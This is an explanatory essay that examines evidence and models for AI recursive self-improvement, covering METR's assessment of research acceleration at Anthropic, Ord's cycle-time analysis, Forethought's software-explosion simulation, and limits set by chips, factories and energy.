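The index may also overstate the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. But METR could also be underestimating the acceleration if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

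Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) offers a partial check from outside the company. It fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while even if AI contributes nothing to research, so acceleration alone isn't evidence of a self-improvement loop.

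### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very uncertain about that number. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR thought a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR still thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

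Outsiders can't check this reasoning properly. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the argument for the 80%. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the most important causal claim in the assessment now rests on METR's judgement. METR says that the public has to rely on that judgement more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret the evidence.

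Staff testimony adds little evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had similarly criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

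Anthropic's own figures were lower than METR's, a difference METR attributes to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7.

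The newer models explain only part of the disagreement. METR also reviewed a public and a private version of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's threshold also counts only acceleration caused by AI, while METR's headline figure counts acceleration from every cause. If AI accounts for only part of the extra progress, the total can reach twofold before AI's contribution does. The table shows the pace that AI's contribution alone would produce, as a multiple of the old pace, for METR's index estimate and both ends of its plausible range.

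| Overall pace | AI causes half of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

On METR's central figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, just short of Anthropic's threshold. On figures near the top of METR's range, Anthropic would have passed the threshold by a wide margin. Cotra, who read METR's report and Anthropic's policy, thinks the company has already passed it. The public evidence is not enough to settle whether it has, but it shows that AI's contribution has probably become large enough to matter.

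METR also looked for obstacles to further acceleration and found no significant limits in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the result. The finding weakens the case for an imminent bottleneck. But Anthropic was adding computing power throughout, so the finding doesn't show that self-improvement would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which is where the estimates of r are most uncertain.

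### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects progress to remain extremely fast compared with other technologies, but he doubts that it will run away. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, a guest post on the Noahpinion blog, Naam (2026) calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

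He argues that, because ideas get harder to find, companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down, so little of its contribution would be left to speed up progress. He also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that large gains in impressive-looking AI numbers bring sharply diminishing returns.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper, models how AI may accelerate AI research and examines whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham drew out the paper's lessons for METR.

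Suppose each unit of progress makes AI better at research and so produces g further units, where g is the strength of the loop. Those produce g² more, and so on. If g is below 1, one unit of progress from outside the loop, such as from extra chips, leads to a total of 1/(1 − g) units. If g is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and the loop keeps going without further outside input.

On the most natural reading of Naam's claim, g is now between 0.1 and 0.2. At those values, the loop adds only 11% to 25% to progress from other sources. It also stops when those sources do, so progress would nearly stop if computing power stopped growing.

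METR's figures allow a rough comparison. If AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.72 times its old level and the effect has settled, g is about 0.42, and the loop would need to be 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself. At the bottom of METR's range, a pace of 1.24 times the old level gives a g of about 0.19, so the loop is about five times too weak, which agrees with Naam. At the top, a pace of 2.6 times the old level gives a g of about 0.62, still below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself.

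This comparison could mislead in either direction. The true g is higher than the calculation suggests if the effect of today's models on research is still building up, and lower if companies have just gained a large one-off benefit from adopting coding agents. The value of g could also change. When AI takes over the last tasks that people do in a research project, people stop being a bottleneck and the loop could strengthen abruptly. Naam's number describes the loop as it works now, so it is a better guide to the next year or two than to fully automated research.

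Naam published on 27 September, before METR disclosed the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, and one of his arguments was that the data showed no runaway acceleration. METR's assessment is strong evidence against the claim that progress hasn't sped up at all, but much weaker evidence against Naam's central claim, since a loop well below the self-sustaining level can still double the pace of progress. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that the field needs better data.

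### Research that AI does not yet do well

Much of this disagreement is about which parts of research AI can take over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly all of the time fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a useful skill, but the test doesn't measure whether AI can choose a research question or find an answer that isn't already known.

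Open-ended research gave a different result. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

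Two cases can't establish a general limit, and Anthropic's unreleased models are newer than those tested. But the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. McCandlish likewise says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The July test also suggests that good engineering isn't enough, since otherwise the agents should have done better.

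Linch draws nearly the opposite lesson from METR's figures. Today's systems can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't run a medium-sized internet business, yet they appear to have accelerated AI research a great deal. To Linch, this suggests that AI research is more like a well-defined field such as mathematics than like entrepreneurship. The two findings are compatible. Most of the hours in a research project may go into well-defined work, which AI can speed up enormously, while the project's success depends on a few judgements that AI still makes badly. Progress would then accelerate until those judgements took up most of the time, and stay near that pace until AI learned to make them well.

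Anthropic tried to measure this handover directly in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection depends on the remaining work being no harder to hand over than the work AI already leads. The July test gives a reason to doubt this, because companies will naturally automate the easiest tasks first.

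### What a finite record can settle

Better measurements would narrow these disagreements, but in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that returns measured over a finite range can't by themselves reveal whether growth will explode or level off. Whether a quantity reaches infinity in a finite time depends on how fast it grows at ever higher levels, and measurements cover only the levels reached so far. Two growth laws can therefore agree on every measurement to date and diverge immediately afterwards.

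The doubling times from the growth law show how much that can matter. Suppose r is 1.2 for ten doublings of software efficiency, and the first takes a month. All ten take 6.3 months, each shorter than the last, and an observer would have an almost perfect record of acceleration. That record would look the same whatever happened next. If r stays at 1.2, the next ten doublings take about two months. If r drops to 0.7 after the tenth, they take about 25 months, and if the software has come close to its ceiling, they never happen.

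The same limit applies to sceptics, because steady or slowing progress while people did most of the research can't rule out acceleration after AI takes over their work. An estimate of g or r is therefore most useful for the next few doublings, and forecasts beyond that need an argument for why returns should hold up or fall.

Some observations should still shift the odds. If Anthropic's next few models keep improving at about twice the old rate, a one-off jump in the rate becomes the better explanation. If each equal gain on the index takes less time than the last while computing power grows no faster than before, g is probably rising. An analyst would have to allow for the laboratories' pauses in training, which can flatten a curve for reasons unrelated to returns.

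Evidence from more than one company would help. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models after pretraining, the main training run on text, had improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI called on other developers to publish the same figures. If they did, outsiders could test whether the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic without trusting evidence they can't see, although better text prediction is only part of what makes a model useful for research.

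Repeating the July test with each new generation of models would show whether AI is acquiring the judgement that its papers lacked. If the original authors began to accept agents' answers to unpublished questions, one of the strongest reasons to expect the acceleration to stall would be gone. Evidence that AI was steadily improving at extrapolating from small experiments would matter as much, because that improvement would ease the computing bottleneck.

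## Estimating how fast and how far software improvement could go

Past returns can't show where self-improvement would stop, but two limits apply whatever the returns are. Each round of self-improvement takes time, which limits how fast AI can improve. A given set of chips can also support only so much capability, however good the software, which limits how far AI can improve without new hardware. AI would probably reach the speed limit first, and much of its improvement could come after that.

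### How short each cycle can get

The growth law treats improvement as continuous, so research speeds up the instant software gets better. But a company has to design a change, test it and often train a new model before the change helps with research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord compares this delay with the one in audio feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. A continuous equation describes the noise well because the steps are short. In AI development the steps can last months or years, and an equation that leaves out the delay can make growth look more explosive than it could be.

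Ord proves a theorem about when growth in steps could carry capability to infinity in a finite time. This happens only if both of these conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the cycles add up without bound.

Capability would pass every level by a fixed date if infinitely many improvement cycles took a finite total time and their gains had no finite total. Both conditions are necessary. If the cycle lengths had no finite total, only a limited number of cycles could finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the gains had a finite total, capability would stay below a fixed level however many cycles finished.

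Whether a model ends in a singularity, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time, is a poor guide to how fast AI would improve over the next ten years. Suppose the first cycle of improvement takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite, even if every cycle multiplies it by a huge and growing factor. Yet about 12,000 of these cycles fit into the first decade. Now suppose that the nth cycle takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n points of capability. Capability then becomes infinite after about 101 years, but it gains only about 10 points in the first decade.

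In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. AI takes over the research that keeps computers doubling in speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. At that rate, infinitely many doublings take four years in total. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed wouldn't need to double each time. It would still become infinite in a finite time if the nth generation of machines were n² times as fast as the first, but not if it were only n times as fast.

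Both models let cycle times shrink towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. Suppose capability doubles every cycle and the first four cycles take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The table compares the results if cycle times keep halving with the results if they can't fall below one month.

| Doublings | Capability | Months taken, no minimum | Months taken, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
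| 4 | 16 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | just under 24 | 28.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 24 | 38.5 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | just under 24 | 48.5 |

With no minimum doubling time, capability passes every finite level before the end of the second year. If doubling always takes at least a month, growth settles into an exponential, but capability still multiplies by 4,096 every year. The first twenty doublings take little more than three years.

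The minimum cycle length makes a large difference. Twenty doublings would take about 27 months if cycles could shrink to a week, six years if they couldn't get below three months, and ten and a half years if they couldn't get below six months. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This would help outsiders judge how much faster the loop could still get.

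Forecasters more often track doubling times, which depend on both the length of a cycle (the generation time) and the gain it brings. A one-second cycle that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-second cycle that quadruples it. If every cycle takes a month but successive cycles multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from a month to less than four days even though the generation time stays the same. A minimum generation time rules out a singularity, but it caps the growth rate only if the gain per cycle is also limited. Ord finds a fixed percentage gain per cycle plausible.

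### Four phases of an explosion

Ord divides the path from human-paced growth to a plateau into four phases, which he numbers from 0 to 3. In the example with a one-month minimum, they would look like this:

- **Phase 0:** Capability doubles every 12 months.
- **Phase 1:** As AI takes over the research, the doubling time falls from 12 months towards one.
- **Phase 2:** Capability doubles every month.
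- **Phase 3:** Growth fades near the ceiling.

If the ceiling is twenty doublings away, the first four happen before phase 2 and most of the other sixteen happen during it. A government that relaxed when progress stopped accelerating could still see capability rise by a factor of tens of thousands.

The plateau might also arrive with little warning. In the logistic equation, the simplest equation for growth towards a ceiling, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so when capability is at 1% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 1%. If capability had been doubling every month, it would go from 1% to half of the ceiling in less than seven months, and reach 99% about seven months after that. A real slowdown could be more gradual, but people might have only months to prepare after the first clear sign of a plateau.

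Ord's phases describe what an intelligence explosion might look like. But in a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause one, though he didn't rule it out.

### What could set the ceiling

Ord lists several points at which self-improvement could stop before reaching the limits of intelligence itself. People sometimes assume it would continue to those limits and produce an all-knowing, perfectly rational AI. The table shows what would have to change for growth to continue past each of Ord's stopping points.

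| Limit | Why improvement stops there | What could restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict chaotic systems | Nothing |
| Resources | The solar system has only one star | Slow expansion to other stars |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | A different kind of computer |
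| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may use its chips far less well than some other design would | A new approach to AI |
| Training data | Some skills leave little written record, or people can't put them into words | New sources of experience |
| The starting AI | Its flaws may hold back every system descended from it | A fresh start from a different system |

A plateau would be permanent only if it came from the limits of intelligence itself. Any other plateau would last until somebody found a way around the obstacle, and a very capable AI would be available to look for one. Getting around some obstacles would require physical construction, which takes longer than changing software. But a new approach to AI might need only one good idea, and nobody could forecast when it would come.

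Growth could also stop well below the best that a given approach allows, because larger and more complicated systems may be harder to improve. Ord notes this possibility, which the growth law leaves out.

A lack of feedback may stop improvement even sooner in some fields. An AI that can't measure whether a change has improved its political judgement, for example, has no good way to decide which changes to keep. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Ord warns that performance may plateau where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the difficulty of evaluation among the obstacles that critics of very fast self-improvement cite.

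AI might therefore plateau at different skill levels in different fields. It could far surpass people at engineering while giving only ordinary advice on how to settle a territorial dispute. Humans would then have many new technologies to govern and little extra help in governing them.

Overall measures of capability can miss such gaps. If AI never failed at the kind of task METR tests, its time horizon on METR's measure would be infinite, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Ord also questions whether every intelligence explosion would end at the same level. If the levels differed, a company whose AI had levelled off couldn't assume that its rivals' AI would stop there too.

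### Simulating an explosion on a fixed stock of chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate both how fast and how far a software intelligence explosion could go. It simulates what happens after an AI company fully automates its research. The simulation starts when the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. It assumes that the company then gets no new chips and never pauses to check whether its AI is safe.

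They measured progress in years of progress at the recent rate. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, has grown roughly tenfold a year, so a year of progress means a tenfold increase. They attributed half of recent progress to software and half to computing power. With the stock of chips fixed, software therefore has to improve twice as fast as before to keep overall progress at its old pace.

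Each run of the simulation uses a different combination of values, drawn at random from ranges for these inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from the first fully automated researchers to the ceiling | 6 | 11 | 16 |

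**The initial speed-up.** Forethought had argued that a company with such AI could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Davidson and Houlden used a simple economic model in which 30 times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast. Making every researcher think 30 times as fast speeds up progress more, by a factor of 5.5, because it doesn't lead to duplicated work. Together, the two changes speed up progress about 15-fold. Surveys of AI researchers gave estimates of 10-, 21- or 28-fold, depending on how the question was worded. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8-fold because less capable AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

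To estimate the returns to research, r, they started from the image-recognition estimate of 1.4, raised it to about 4 for more capable models and better fine-tuning, and then cut it to 1.2 for the fixed stock of chips and for returns that worsen before full automation arrives. This r already accounts for the share of research that depends on experiments, so progress still accelerates when r exceeds 1. But they assume that thinking can partly replace experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If the elasticity is lower, scarce computing power would slow progress more than the simulation shows.

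To estimate how far software is from its limits, they began with the human brain. A lifetime of human learning takes roughly 10^24 computing operations, and they guessed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10^28. AI could therefore become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning, and they widened this range to between two and six. They then listed ways software might surpass human learning and estimated how many times more efficient each could make it.

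| Possible advantage over human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data for each connection in the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining and extending the best human variations | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
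| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest factor in the list comes from a scaling rule for language models that calls for about 20 pieces of training data per adjustable connection. The brain has around 10^14 connections, but thirty years of experience at one data point a second supplies only about 10^9 data points. This rule may not apply to brains, but if it does, people are severely undertrained.

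Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and the high ones about 14. Davidson and Houlden reduced the 14 to 10 because it seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between early automated researchers and human learning gives the range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude used in the simulation.

### How the simulated explosion slows down

After each doubling of software, the simulation sets the length of the next one by a simple rule:

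next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The exponent p measures how strongly extra research labour speeds up progress. Davidson and Houlden gave it a median of 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6, because researchers duplicate one another's work and need computing power. At that median and an r of 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. In a typical run, progress would start fast but wouldn't accelerate much.

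Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress therefore stops accelerating when r drops to 1, long before software stops improving. The table shows how many orders of magnitude software could gain before acceleration ends.

| Starting r | Ceiling 6 orders away | Ceiling 11 orders away | Ceiling 16 orders away |
|---|---|---|---|
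| 0.6 | never accelerates | never accelerates | never accelerates |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

In a run with the median values, progress starts to slow after less than two of the eleven orders of magnitude. Halfway to the ceiling, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Three-quarters of the way there, it takes about 60% longer, and eleven-twelfths of the way there, more than six times as long. Because these increases compound, improvement can practically stop well short of the ceiling. People would experience this as a plateau, even though better software was still possible.

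The steady decline in r is an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say it could be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if further gains needed huge experiments that the company couldn't run. They might also stay high until software came within a factor of ten of the ceiling, in which case progress would accelerate for much longer and then stop abruptly.

### What the simulation found

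The table shows the share of runs in which a given amount of overall progress happened in a short period. For comparison, the last column shows what that share would be if software kept improving at its initial pace and never reached a ceiling, using the same range of initial speed-ups.

| Overall progress | Period | Share of runs | Constant pace, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
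| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year results to about 60% and 20%. Assuming a constant pace gives nearly the same figures, because the median speed-up produces four years of progress a year without any acceleration. Some runs accelerate and others slow down, and over a year these effects roughly cancel out. The returns to research matter much more for the four-month results, where accelerating runs double the chance of three years' progress.

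Most of the runs that make three years' progress in one year also make that much progress within some four-month period. People could therefore have much less time to react than the one-year figures suggest, and the explosion might be largely over before a legislature finished its first round of hearings.

GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, came out three years before the model behind the first ChatGPT, which in turn came out three years before OpenAI's o3. Another jump as large as either of these would start from AI that already matched human experts at AI research. Davidson and Houlden illustrate six years' worth of progress with estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company might go from 30,000 AIs that match top human researchers and think at 30 times human speed to 30 million that think at 120 times human speed. Each of the 30 million would surpass a top expert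 by about three times as much as a top expert surpasses a typical one.

The lowest ceiling in the simulation is also six years of progress. If the simulation's assumptions are right, better software could in principle produce superhuman AI researchers on existing chips in every run, although runs with low returns might stall first. Superhuman skill at AI research wouldn't guarantee superintelligence in every other field, for the same reasons that an uneven plateau is possible.

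The results change little when Davidson and Houlden allow for the time needed to train each new model. With the median speed-up, software would double about every 11 days, so a three-month training run would span eight doublings. In this version, the company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, halving their length whenever the pace of progress doubles. The chance of ten years' progress in one year is then 19%. But they set no minimum training time, the limit Ord considers most likely to end acceleration. A minimum would matter most in the fastest scenarios, so leaving it out probably makes the 12% chance of ten years' progress in four months too high.

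Another version has AI gradually speed up research over five years before full automation. It raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%. Davidson and Houlden think the chance rises mainly because they also used higher values for r and for the distance to the ceiling.

### How much depends on guesswork

Critics object that the simulation looks far more rigorous than its inputs justify. They ask why a fundamentally better learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or three million, since known physical limits barely constrain the figure. They also point out that some estimates behind the initial speed-up were guesses by five laboratory employees.

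Davidson has accepted much of this criticism. He agreed that the figure for better algorithms is especially poorly grounded, and that the real uncertainty about the ceiling is much wider than the simulation's range. But he denied that the model is too elaborate, saying that its core is four lines of code. Stating each guess as a number lets critics substitute their own, and he and Houlden published an online version for that purpose. In their paper, they call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and advise readers not to trust the exact figures.

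He also argued that some evidence constrains the answer. Returns to research may already be below 1, which would make a long explosion unlikely. Ten years' progress would require about ten orders of magnitude of efficiency gains from software alone, more than machine learning has ever achieved. Epoch AI, for example, found that the computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it didn't find much larger gains for any other level of performance. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure how little computing power a company needs to reproduce an old capability. The simulation's ceiling is on how much capability a company can get from a fixed amount of computing power, and nobody has measured past gains of that kind nearly as well.

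The critics' point about the ceiling affects some results far more than others. When Davidson raised the limit on software gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, his 60% estimate for three years' progress in one year barely changed, but his 20% estimate for ten years' progress rose by about ten percentage points.

The 60% figure depends most on the guess about the initial speed-up, which can be compared with recent measurements at Anthropic. METR estimated that overall progress there had reached 1.9 times its old pace. If software supplied half of the progress at the old pace and computing power still contributes as much as before, software must now be improving about 2.8 times as fast. People still direct most of the research, so a speed-up of only 2 after full automation looks too low. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic kept adding chips, whereas the simulated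 company can't. Even so, the estimate makes three years' progress in one year somewhat more plausible than it was when Davidson and Houlden published.

No comparable measurement exists for the later stages, where forecasts differ most. According to Davidson and Houlden, the sceptics Erdil and Barnett doubted that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden themselves see only about a 20% chance of faster progress than in the median forecast of AI 2027, a scenario in which roughly ten years' progress happens in 13 months.

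The post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes such disagreements to a lack of strong evidence, since past studies have relied on flawed data and on Jones's equation. A laboratory could get better evidence by giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power and AI help, then comparing how much each team improved the same model. If extra AI help stopped mattering once computing power ran short, the early plateau that sceptics expect would become much more likely. If the teams with more AI help kept making more progress than the others, an explosion could continue for several orders of magnitude before it needed more chips.

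## Estimating when chips, factories and energy would restart growth

On a fixed stock of chips, a software explosion ends when better algorithms run out. But AI that has levelled off could still design better chips, and robots could build more of them. Extra computing power improves AI even if its software stays the same, and it also allows new software suited to the new chips. A software plateau therefore lasts only until more and better chips restart growth, which could happen within months or take about ten years.

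### Three ways for AI to improve AI

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divide self-improvement into three feedback loops. The table shows their estimates, which they call very rough.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
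| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to print enough chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude, plus 9 with all the sun's energy |

The loops that start last are also the most likely to accelerate. AI companies can automate software research first because it is entirely virtual and they already have records of how their own staff work. Chip research is harder to automate because specialists outside the AI companies pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Automating chip production would take advanced robots, which have improved more slowly than other kinds of AI.

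Hardware has higher odds because of its returns. Historically, r for chip research has been about 5 when all its inputs grow together. Davidson and colleagues expect lower returns in future, because AI would multiply only the cognitive work and chips are nearing physical limits, but they think returns would probably stay above the threshold. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output doubles with input even if the robots never improve. Scarce raw materials could lower these returns, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

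The odds of acceleration rise to about 75% for software and chip technology together, and to about 90% for all three feedback loops. These estimates don't account for regulation or war, so the real chance is lower.

### How much room hardware adds

The room for growth in each feedback loop adds up to about 23 orders of magnitude of effective compute using energy captured on Earth, and about 32 using the sun's entire energy output. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, this is 23 to 32 years of progress. It would be enough for about eight to eleven jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

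The software figure is the least certain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts it at about 13 orders of magnitude, possibly more. The figure for chip technology, about six orders of magnitude, depends on Landauer's limit, the physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. Chips of the present kind could improve by only about two orders of magnitude, and the other four would require a new kind of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids Landauer's limit, might allow further gains.

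Only about seven of the 20 orders of magnitude in hardware are therefore available with chips like today's and energy captured on Earth. That is still a ten-million-fold increase in computing power, so physical limits wouldn't keep AI on a software plateau. The length of the plateau depends on how fast people and machines can build chips, factories and energy supplies.

### How factories could build more factories

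An industrial explosion would begin once AI and robots could do all the work of building more robots, factories and power plants. Today, a company that builds a second factory also has to find workers for it. If factories could make the workers too, the limit on growth would be how quickly machines could copy themselves.

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates that limit in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He then uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested all its output. The table shows the doubling times implied by his growth rates as he adds each cost in turn.

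| What the calculation includes | Round-the-clock shifts with normal stoppages | No stoppages at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

Robots make little difference to the result because they would be cheap compared with the labour they replace. A $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row would rise only from 11 months to about 18.

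These figures assume that factories keep using today's methods, which suit expensive human workers. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes offices and other things that only people need, and lets each industry choose cheaper, shorter-lived equipment or older techniques. A steel mill from 1947 needs many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, which makes sense when labour is nearly free. With such changes, the economy could double every four to eight months without any new inventions.

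The present economy couldn't start growing at that pace, because it produces too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses energy production to measure the economy's size, since everything requires energy and power plants are slow to expand. In its model, if the economy saves half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. In a simpler version of the model, the first doubling takes about twelve years if investors put only 0.1% of GDP into automated industry, so a few determined investors could start the process, though slowly.

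Robot makers are a long way from this. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, robot output now doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of high-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. In the fastest version of Binder's transition, the economy has more than 20 million robots after about four years, or five million a year on average. Manufacturers would first have to raise the gearbox limit tenfold. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise, but the need for new factories makes Binder's first few years look optimistic.

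### Construction, energy, materials and permission

Most factories take one to two years to build, and a new chip factory takes years. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish large buildings in three to six months. Standard machinery arrives within weeks of an order, but some specialised equipment takes more than a year.

A large new power supply may take longer, because turbines and transformers have order backlogs of several years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves these backlogs out because they measure the length of the queue, not the time it takes to build a turbine. That is reasonable for a mature robot economy, which could build more turbine factories. But a developer trying to restart AI progress in the first year or two of a plateau would have to join the queue or outbid other buyers, so an estimate of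 a short plateau should include the wait.

Advanced chips could delay AI progress even while the rest of the economy booms. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that leading-edge chip production would be very hard to scale up because it is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by expanding production, but he hadn't studied the question in detail. His answer applies better to the growth of a robot economy than to a plateau in AI, because a robot economy could grow for years on simpler chips, whereas the plateau ends only when the most capable systems get more computing power.

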